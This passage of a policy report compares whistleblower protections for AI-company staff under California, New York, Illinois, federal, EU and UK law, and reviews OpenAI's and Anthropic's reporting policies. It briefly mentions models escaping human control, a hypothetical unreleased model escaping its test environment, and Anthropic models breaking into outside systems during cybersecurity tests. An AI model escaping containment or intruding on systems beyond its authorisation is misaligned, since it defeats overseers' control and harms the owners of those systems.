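The rule matters because these disputes are often about motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof might not have helped her, because a child-safety concern is unlikely to meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

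An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, which may keep her in her job, and can recover attorney's fees if she wins. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. It must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and it cannot suspend the order because the company appeals. The order doesn't stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

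California's own penalties are small. LawAI puts the Labor Code fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also has penalties of up to $1 million, but they apply to failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the company's own safety framework, and don't cover failing to provide the anonymous channel.

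### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry, including those who are not "covered". It protects them when they report a suspected violation of law to a public agency (including the police), a superior, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must again have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation. SB 53 expressly leaves this section in force for employees who report violations of SB 53 itself.

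Before 2026, a team that ignored its company's safety framework might have broken no law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company skipped a test its framework requires can now report it as a violation of state law, without having to estimate how many people might die.

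According to CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024), California's SB 497 presumes retaliation if an employer disciplines or dismisses someone within 90 days of certain activity that the Labor Code protects. If the employer gives a legitimate reason, the employee then has to prove the claim. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such presumption.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect reports about dangers that break no law, and it doesn't cover contractors. LawAI notes that AI companies frequently hire contractors for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee, but only after losing the work.

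### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Critics think the legislature made too many concessions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* credits the law for its internal channel and workplace notices, but warns that its limits on who may report and what they may report could further discourage employees with reasonable concerns from reporting them.

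LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries unprecedented, since New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It also objects that the definition could exclude a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The definition could also exclude a cyberattack of any size if a person directed the model to carry it out. Dangers from a new technology are hard to quantify, and LawAI worries that employees who cannot tell whether a risk is large enough will keep quiet.

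SB 53's limits are defensible. The employees it covers are probably the best placed to judge these risks, which LawAI itself counts as an advantage because their reports should be better informed. LawAI also thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The high threshold keeps ordinary product complaints out of a process designed for disasters, and people SB 53 does not cover can still report violations under section 1102.5.

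The defence works fairly well for permanent staff at a large developer with a detailed framework, because they can usually describe a serious safety failure as a breach of that framework. If the company promises to run a named test before every release, any employee can report a skipped test as a violation, but if it promises only "appropriate testing", skipping the same test may violate nothing. Because the company writes the framework, it can reduce the number of protected reports by making the rules vaguer, and many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already thin. The defence hardly works for contractors, who may know as much about a model's dangers as any employee.

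### New York and Illinois

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower section, though it leaves rights under other laws intact. The bill as introduced, the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general, and amendments signed in March 2026 removed that section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the removal in an earlier amendment to the bill.

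New York's protections are better than California's in some respects. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees, as well as individuals working as independent contractors. They may tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe violates a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and they don't have to establish a catastrophic risk. But the law protects a report to a public body only if the worker first made a good-faith effort to notify the employer. There are exceptions, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

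New York's AI law does not require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report, or brief directors on reports. A contractor there may have a stronger legal claim than one in California but no safe channel for reporting.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's definition of a covered employee, the two subjects a report may cover, and the requirements for notices, an anonymous reporting process, monthly updates and quarterly briefings. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the recipients of protected reports. It omits California's clauses on attorney's fees, burden of proof and temporary court orders, and it creates no right to sue.

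An Illinois employee would therefore sue under the state's broader, general Whistleblower Act. It forbids retaliation against any employee who tells a supervisor, principal officer or board member about a practice that the employee believes in good faith violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Very few whistleblower laws name board members so plainly, and this one gives the clearest protection in any of the three states to employees who use a channel designed to reach the board.

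The new act also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act forbidding retaliation for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the AI law. The sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a journalist, but a court might read it more narrowly. Illinois does not require companies to have or follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028, so an employee who reports during 2027 that the company broke its framework may not be reporting a violation of Illinois law.

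These protections depend on where a person works. LawAI notes that California's rules cover only employees whose contracts are under California law, so a researcher in San Francisco and a teammate in New York can have different rights.

### The federal gap

Most federal whistleblower laws cover a single industry or subject, and none covers AI safety in general. Two of the broader laws, both mainly about securities, can apply to technology companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, violations of securities rules, or certain other frauds, even if they report only to a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, securities whistleblowers can go straight to federal court, have years to do so, and can recover double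 their lost pay.

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protections against retaliation, which are more generous than Sarbanes-Oxley's, cover only people who have given information to the SEC, because the law defines a whistleblower that way. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him soon afterwards. He did not file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within the 180-day limit and sued under Dodd-Frank instead.

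An employee of a listed company who reports fraud only internally is therefore still protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, but has only a short time to file a complaint. One report to the SEC before the retaliation would add Dodd-Frank's protection. Whistleblowers' lawyers thus have a clear reason to recommend reporting to the SEC, even to a client who would rather keep the matter inside the company.

Neither law is well suited to reports about most AI dangers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is not a securities violation, so employees would have to argue that the company defrauded investors by breaking a safety promise. The complaint OpenAI employees made to the SEC in 2024 was about the company's staff agreements. Most of Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply to privately held developers, but the law covers subsidiaries of listed companies, such as Google's AI businesses.

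*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a listed company's private subsidiary rather than the company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. The law had been in force for twelve years by then, so how a new statute defines who is covered matters a great deal to the people who use it first.

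### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) would close much of the federal gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sponsored the Senate bill, and senators from both parties joined him. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a small start-up as well as OpenAI.

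The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The second is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The reporter needs only to reasonably believe that they are reporting one of these. Protected reports can go to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company who the reporter reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or deal with the misconduct.

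Employers could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against such a person. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53. A person would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the person could take the case to a federal court, with a jury. A person who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first.

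Gitau and colleagues, who work for groups that campaign for whistleblower protection, support the bill but propose many amendments. The most important amendment concerns the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase would make a whistleblower prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, which no comparable federal law requires. They also argue that any cosmetic response would give the company a defence. The phrase is a particular problem for internal reports because the first person to tell a company about a danger does so before the company has had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure yet to report. However, staff at AI companies discuss dangerous capabilities every day, and the phrase may be meant to separate neglected dangers from routine findings. The courts would need years to settle what it means.

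They also want the bill to protect outside evaluators. A researcher at an evaluation group may see a developer report test results selectively, but the bill's definition doesn't cover the researcher, who has no contract with the developer. The suggested wording would include anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Another amendment would protect reports about violations of AI-related state law. Without it, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 gets no federal protection unless the breach also involves a security lapse, a federal violation or a danger the company has neglected.

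The proposed amendment on shares would count equity as part of back pay, because the sums at stake keep people silent. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earns that amount, half in shares, and loses a year's pay plus another $2 million in unvested shares. If a court counted only salary as back pay, doubling it would yield $557,000, or about 22% of the $2.56 million loss. The court might award more as damages, but there is little case law on unvested shares.

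Other proposals include:

- a presumption of retaliation for 90 days after a report;
- fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and criminal penalties for individuals;
- temporary court orders, as in California;
- protection for employees whose visas depend on the employer;
- a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, modelled on an SEC rule;
- protection for public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

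The last would be new in American law and is likely to meet the most resistance, because people worry it could spread trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one in January unless it passes in the next few weeks. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a mandate from voters to address AI but find it unclear what form the effort will take. A House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial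 Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

### Could Congress override the states?

Grassley's bill contains no clause that overrides state law, so passing it would add to the protections in California, Illinois and New York. Other federal proposals might weaken them. Cooley noted that the White House urged Congress in March to override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators were discussing in September a measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, whose effect on state whistleblower protections will depend on the final wording of its clause on state laws.

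A federal override could weaken protection for whistleblowers even if it left the whistleblower sections alone. Most Californian employees rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of violations. If Congress stopped California from requiring companies to follow their safety frameworks, skipping a test would no longer violate state law, and a report about it would lose that protection.

### Four people and one incomplete test

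Suppose a large frontier developer in California releases a model after finishing only six of the ten sets of biological-weapons tests that its safety framework requires before release. The published launch report describes the testing as complete. Four people find out: the safety tester who ran the tests, a marketer who saw the test log while checking the launch announcement, a self-employed contractor who helped attack the model, and a former employee who heard about it from an old colleague two months after leaving.

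The table shows whether the law would protect each of them if they told a manager with the power to act. The New York column assumes they worked there instead.

| Person | California, framework requires the test | California, no rule requires it | New York's general law | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Yes | Only for a catastrophic risk | Yes, for a violation or a danger | Yes, for a neglected danger |
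| Marketer | Yes | No | Yes, for a violation or a danger | Yes, for a neglected danger |
| Contractor | Probably not | No | Yes, for a violation or a danger | Yes, for a neglected danger |
| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for a violation or a danger | Yes, for a neglected danger |

The tester has the most options. She is almost certainly a covered employee, so she can tell her manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the Attorney General or a federal authority, or use the anonymous process. An incomplete test does not by itself show a "specific and substantial danger", because it leaves unknown whether the model is dangerous. If she writes only that the model might be unsafe, the company can answer that she had no evidence of a catastrophic risk. If she writes that the team completed six of the ten test sets the framework requires, she is reporting a violation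 and does not need to show any danger. If the six finished sets also produced alarming results, she should report those as well.

The marketer is probably not a covered employee, but under section 1102.5 he can report to his own manager, to an employee with authority to investigate, or to a government agency that the company broke its framework. He may have the better evidence on one point, because he can check the published claim that testing was complete against the log. SB 53 requires the company to open its anonymous channel only to covered employees, but LawAI thinks any employee can most likely use it to report a violation. If the framework had promised no particular test and the launch report had been accurate, he would have no protection in California for saying that the model worried him. In either case, he would not be protected for telling a friend in another department.

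The contractor may know more about the model's weaknesses than the marketer does but has less legal protection. Neither of California's laws covers contractors, so the company could end the contract the day after a report. The contractor's best hope would be to persuade a court that the job was really employment. In New York, the contractor would be protected when reporting to a supervisor. A researcher at an outside evaluation group would have less protection than the marketer or the contractor, since even the federal bill would not protect the researcher from the developer.

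The former employee no longer has a manager, and SB 53 does not mention people who have left. The company can't dismiss him, but it may be able to threaten his shares or sue him over a confidentiality agreement. If he had reported the problem while still employed and lost his job for it, he could bring a claim as someone who was an employee at the time. Because he learned of it only after leaving, it is unclear whether California law protects him. The federal bill would protect him, because it explicitly covers former employees and forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". Until something like it passes, he should see a lawyer before he contacts the company. The old colleague who told him about the problem is in a better position to report it.

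## Which reports are protected under European Union and United Kingdom law

The contractor and the former employee in that example would have been better protected in the European Union, where a general whistleblower law covers both groups in every industry. The United Kingdom also has a general law, which protects fewer kinds of people but more kinds of report. Neither has a whistleblower statute written for AI, but the EU extended its general law to breaches of its AI Act in August 2026, and the UK government is asking whether its law is adequate for AI risks.

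### What the EU Directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee in Dublin therefore relies on an Irish statute, which may give more protection than the Directive but not less.

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants. A freelance red-teamer would qualify, as would an outside evaluator under contract to the developer. The Directive also protects colleagues who help someone report.

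The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, public health, privacy or network security. The reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true when reporting it. Reasonable suspicions count, including suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen.

The Directive requires every private employer with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a developer with 300 staff in a Dublin subsidiary generally can't rely only on a channel at its American headquarters. OpenAI's policy has a separate appendix for EU staff. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and tell the reporter within three months of the acknowledgement what it has done or plans to do. A reporter may therefore hear nothing for three months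 after the acknowledgement, whereas California requires monthly updates. The Directive doesn't require anyone to brief the board, and it leaves each state to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

Only the staff who receive or follow up a report may know who made it, unless the reporter explicitly agrees to wider disclosure. The main other exception is a legal duty to reveal the reporter's name in an official investigation or court case.

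The Directive's rule on proof favours employees more than SB 53 does. In court, an employee must show that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the employer retaliated, unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds for its action. The Californian tester whose company laid her off six weeks after her report had to find evidence that the report contributed to the decision, but in the EU she would not need the e-mails. The Directive's preamble adds that the employer should show its action had no link at all to the report, so proving that it would probably have laid her off anyway might not be enough. The standard of proof the employer must meet depends on national law.

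A reporter may go straight to a public authority without telling the company first. Governments should encourage people to report internally when the company can deal with the problem and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but they can't require it, whereas New York generally does.

The conditions for public disclosure are much narrower. The Directive protects someone who has reported to an authority, with or without an internal report, and has seen no appropriate action within the time limit. It also protects someone who has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that going to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. An employee who calls a journalist after her company ignores her report, without trying a regulator, would have to rely on one of those beliefs.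 A guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that member states have implemented public disclosure differently, often allowing it only as a last resort.

### How the AI Act comes under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports about the AI Act were not automatically protected, but those that also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security might have been. AIWI argued that the Act was a product safety law and that the Directive therefore already covered it. That argument could still matter to someone who lost their job for reporting in the spring of 2026.

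The EU amended the Act a few days before Article 87 took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until those duties apply, an employee who reports that such a system does not meet them is probably not reporting an infringement.

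The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models, which matter most at a frontier developer. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation that harms people, and damage to their fundamental rights. Because of these duties, many reports about danger are also reports about a breach. For example, an evaluator who finds that her company never assessed a released model for loss of control can report that as an infringement.

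### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model, or of an AI system that the Office supervises. Pingen includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies in this group. They can report suspected violations of the Act and other harmful practices.

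A person can anonymously send the EU AI Office a report and documents in any official EU language. Through the tool's secure inbox, they can then answer the Office's questions and follow progress without revealing their identity. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, thought the commitments were strong but could not verify them in practice.

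The Office also has a complaint tool for the general public. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, this tool doesn't accept anonymous complaints, so an employee who uses it by mistake could reveal their name.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the whistleblower tool or what came of their reports. Even if the Office keeps its promises, an employee could wait almost three weeks to learn whether it will take the case. That may be soon enough for a report about a missing risk assessment, but not for one about agents breaking into another company's servers.

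### Dangers that break no European rule

A model can be dangerous without breaking any EU rule. A clause of the AI Act, reproduced by the research project ETO, excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. An engineer in Europe who sees an unreleased model escape from its test environment may therefore have no infringement of the Act to report. She could argue that the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks that arise during development, and that the company's other models are already on the market. A court would have to decide whether that is enough. Until then, she might do better to report a breach of network security or privacy law, if the escape involved one.

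The gap also includes models below the systemic-risk threshold and disputes over judgement. If a company has properly assessed a risk and accepted a level of risk that an employee considers reckless, the employee may have nothing unlawful to report. However, the Directive treats acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules as breaches, so a company that runs a test designed to find nothing could be in breach even if it complies with the letter of the Act.

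The AI Office accepts reports from people working outside the EU, but AIWI points out that they are protected against retaliation only if EU law governs their contract. An employee in California who writes to the Office would have to rely on the Office's confidentiality. SB 53 would not protect her, because its list of protected recipients includes no foreign regulator. AIWI suggests that some Americans could qualify for protection as securities whistleblowers, but they would need to report to the SEC separately and should see a lawyer first.

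### The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain's protections date from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They apply in England, Wales and Scotland. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows a listed type of wrongdoing. rradar's *What is whistleblowing?* gives the categories:

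- criminal offences;
- failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- miscarriages of justice;
- danger to someone's health and safety;
- damage to the environment;
- covering up any of these;
- sexual harassment, since April 2026.

Danger to health and safety is the most useful category for AI staff because it does not require a breach of a legal obligation. A tester who believes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon does not have to identify a law the company has broken, or show that more than 50 people might be harmed. The danger must already exist or be likely. An employer might argue that a 2% chance of an attack is not "likely", and the worker could answer that people exposed to such a chance are already in danger. The worker's reading seems better, since the statute refers to people being endangered rather than hurt.

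Some AI risks don't fit the list well. Stolen model weights may endanger nobody until someone uses them, and a model that manipulates voters may never threaten anyone's health. The law also protects disclosures of information, so "the model gave usable help in six of twenty attempts" is safer to write than "this launch is reckless".

UK law covers employees, agency workers, trainees and some other workers, but not everyone who is genuinely self-employed. According to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026), an employee can claim automatically unfair dismissal if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, with no minimum length of service and no statutory cap on compensation. This test is harder to meet than California's, under which an employee might win even if the report played only a minor part in the dismissal.

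British law does not generally require employers to have a whistleblowing policy, investigate reports or give feedback, although some regulated sectors have their own rules. A tester in London may therefore have good legal protection but nobody designated to receive her report.

Workers can usually report outside their employer without reporting internally first. If they go to a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other body on an official list, they must reasonably believe that their information is substantially true and that it falls within that body's remit. Workers who report to their employer don't have to meet the "substantially true" test.

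No body on the UK's list of prescribed persons specialises in AI safety. Grant Thornton's research report *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* found no prescribed person for the technology sector. It also found that public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of qualifying disclosures. An AI employee has to fit the danger into another regulator's remit, such as the Information Commissioner's for misuse of personal data or the Health and Safety Executive's for dangers arising from work. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but is not a regulator. A worker who took a concern there would probably have to meet the same stricter conditions as one who went to the press.

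### What the UK government may change

In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) opened a consultation on reforming the law. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027. One question is whether the categories of wrongdoing cover risks from AI, including risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). Public safety mostly fits the existing health and safety category, so a new category would help most with risks to national security and critical infrastructure.

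The UK government is also considering whether to drop the "substantially true" test for reports to regulators, and whether to protect more people. It thinks some self-employed people have a stronger case for protection than volunteers, which could help freelance red-teamers. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) describes a possible requirement that private employers with 50 or more employees maintain a whistleblowing procedure and take reasonable steps to assess each report. This would bring UK law closer to EU law. The firm expects the government to respond in 2027.

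A separate proposal would let the Serious Fraud Office pay people who report economic crime, wherever they live. HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) notes that comparable schemes typically pay 10% to 30% of the money recovered. An employee of an AI company might qualify by reporting that the company defrauded investors with false safety claims, but not by reporting only that a model is dangerous.

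None of these proposals would by itself give AI staff a regulator to report to. Ministers would have to add a suitable body to the list of prescribed persons to do that.

### The same report in Paris, London and San Francisco

Suppose a large frontier developer has more than 50 staff in each of these cities. In testing, an unreleased model gives useful advice to someone planning a poisoning, and the testers think it could help an attacker kill about a dozen people. The company's safety framework sets limits only for mass-casualty weapons. Managers know the result and plan to release the model anyway, which no law or company rule forbids. A safety tester in each office sends the same report to the company's head of safety.

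The employee in Paris has no breach of EU law to report, so the Directive's minimum protections would do little for her. But France's Sapin II law, which parliament broadened in 2022, also protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest in good faith and without direct payment. A model that could help kill a dozen people should count as such a threat, although a French court might ask how concrete the threat was.

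The employee in London is probably protected too, since she reasonably believes that people's lives are in danger. The two main Californian laws do not protect the same report in San Francisco, because Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law and a dozen deaths fall below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The table also shows what would change if the testers reasonably believed the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds in one attack, and going ahead was still legal.

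| Office | About a dozen deaths | Hundreds of deaths | Must the company run an internal channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Probably protected, under French law | Probably protected, under French law | Yes |
| London | Probably protected | Probably protected | No general duty |
| San Francisco | Not protected | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial | Yes, for covered employees |

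The Californian employee could use the company's anonymous channel in either case, but in the first case she would have no claim under these laws if someone identified her. If the three testers work together, the colleague in London or Paris is the safer person to sign the report, though this would do little to protect the colleague in San Francisco if her name is on the test log.

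## Designing the reporting channel

Whether the tester works in Paris, London or San Francisco, her company has to decide who opens her report and whether that person can find out who wrote it. The law leaves most of these choices to companies. California, for example, requires a reasonable process for anonymous reports but does not specify who should read them.

Two general guides are useful for designing a reporting channel. ISO 37002, the 2021 international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, gives recommendations rather than requirements, based on trust, impartiality and protection. The anti-corruption group Transparency International also has best-practice principles, which AIWI used to assess OpenAI's policy. Both guides are for organisations of every kind, so neither covers situations such as a report about a test result that only four people have seen.

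Only two of the nine AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers misconduct and AI safety. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

| Design choice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
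| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and directors, and apparently some outside research partners |
| First reader | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Report about the first reader | General check for conflicts of interest | Goes to the president, or to another leader the reporter names |
| Anonymous two-way messages | Yes | Yes |

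### What staff may report

A channel that accepts only reports of law-breaking is the easiest to run, because lawyers know how to establish whether someone broke a law. But it would have excluded most of the concerns behind the "Right to Warn" letter. Breaches of the safety framework are nearly as easy to check, since a team either ran a required test or didn't. A channel open to any serious danger also covers risks nobody foresaw when writing the framework, though it attracts more disagreements with decisions informed people have already made.

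ISO 37002 and Transparency International's guide both favour the widest scope for what can be reported. ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, including risks to public health and safety. Transparency International's definition of whistleblowing covers hazardous activities as well as illegal ones.

OpenAI accepts all three kinds of report but sorts them into two categories. "Misconduct" is a violation of law or company policy, such as fraud or harassment, or a workplace health and safety risk. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards against known misuse, and new risks from a model's growing abilities. In its much shorter *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), OpenAI asked staff to report suspected misconduct, and AIWI had found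 it unclear what would trigger an independent investigation under that policy.

A report's category matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews AI Safety Concerns, and it does not consider that review a formal investigation. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is a good test for most safety concerns.

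The test works less well for breaches of the safety framework, which can fall into either category. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it also lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of an AI Safety Concern. Suppose a tester finds that a team released a model without a required test. She can't know whether the team skipped it deliberately or forgot. If Compliance assumes that the team forgot, nobody investigates whether the breach was deliberate. It would be safer to treat every apparent breach as possible misconduct until someone has checked.

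Anthropic describes three routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It handles other misconduct under policies that were not public when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared. An employee worried about a danger that does not violate the RSP would therefore probably have to use the forum, and Anthropic mentions anonymity only for the RSP channel.

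Anthropic treats the RSP as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. That framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are not among the RSP's current thresholds. An employee who sees a team skip a required cyberattack test may therefore be looking at a breach of California law that falls outside the anonymous channel's stated subject. This case is realistic, because Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests this year. Anthropic may well accept such a report anyway, or have an unpublished policy that covers it, but naming both frameworks in the public policy would remove the doubt.

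Reports about the two frameworks may also differ in legal protection. Anthropic's policy describes internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, and AIWI wanted to clarify the legal basis. In California, a breach of the framework that a company uses to comply with SB 53 is easier to present as a violation of law than a breach of a voluntary framework.

If a channel covers only breaches of a framework, the company changes what staff can report whenever it rewrites the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after the first version. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 weakened a commitment to pause unilaterally, so that the company would only consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. An employee who thought the company should have paused could have reported a breach under the old text,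 but may have no breach to report under the new one. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges.

A company can avoid most of these problems by accepting any serious concern and sorting the reports itself. OpenAI comes close, since it invites people to report something even if they are unsure whether it counts as misconduct. But it also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and "meaningful debate" behind it. Someone who wasn't present for the decision can't judge that, and a nervous employee may treat the question as a reason to stay silent. Asking only which fact the decision-makers lacked would be less likely to discourage reports.

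### Who may report

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. AIWI noted that OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to more people than SB 53's "covered employees" and urged other companies to do the same. If only covered employees could use the channel, the marketer who compared the launch announcement with the test log might have had no anonymous way to report the difference.

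OpenAI asks contractors' staff to go to their own employer first if a concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. This is reasonable for a pay dispute at a staffing agency, but an agency that depends on OpenAI's business has little reason to pass on bad news about an OpenAI model. The rule is in the part of the policy about misconduct, so it may not apply to AI Safety Concerns, but a freelance red-teamer could easily miss that.

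Only the policy's appendix for the European Union explicitly covers former employees. Extending this coverage to other countries would take little effort, because former employees can still reach a reporting website that doesn't require a company login.

Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members. AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but wanted to confirm this. If so, an outside evaluator who found that Anthropic had misreported a test would have a recognised way to tell the company. A policy can't give that evaluator the legal protection they lack, but a company could promise in the evaluator's contract not to end the work because of a report.

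### Who reads the report first

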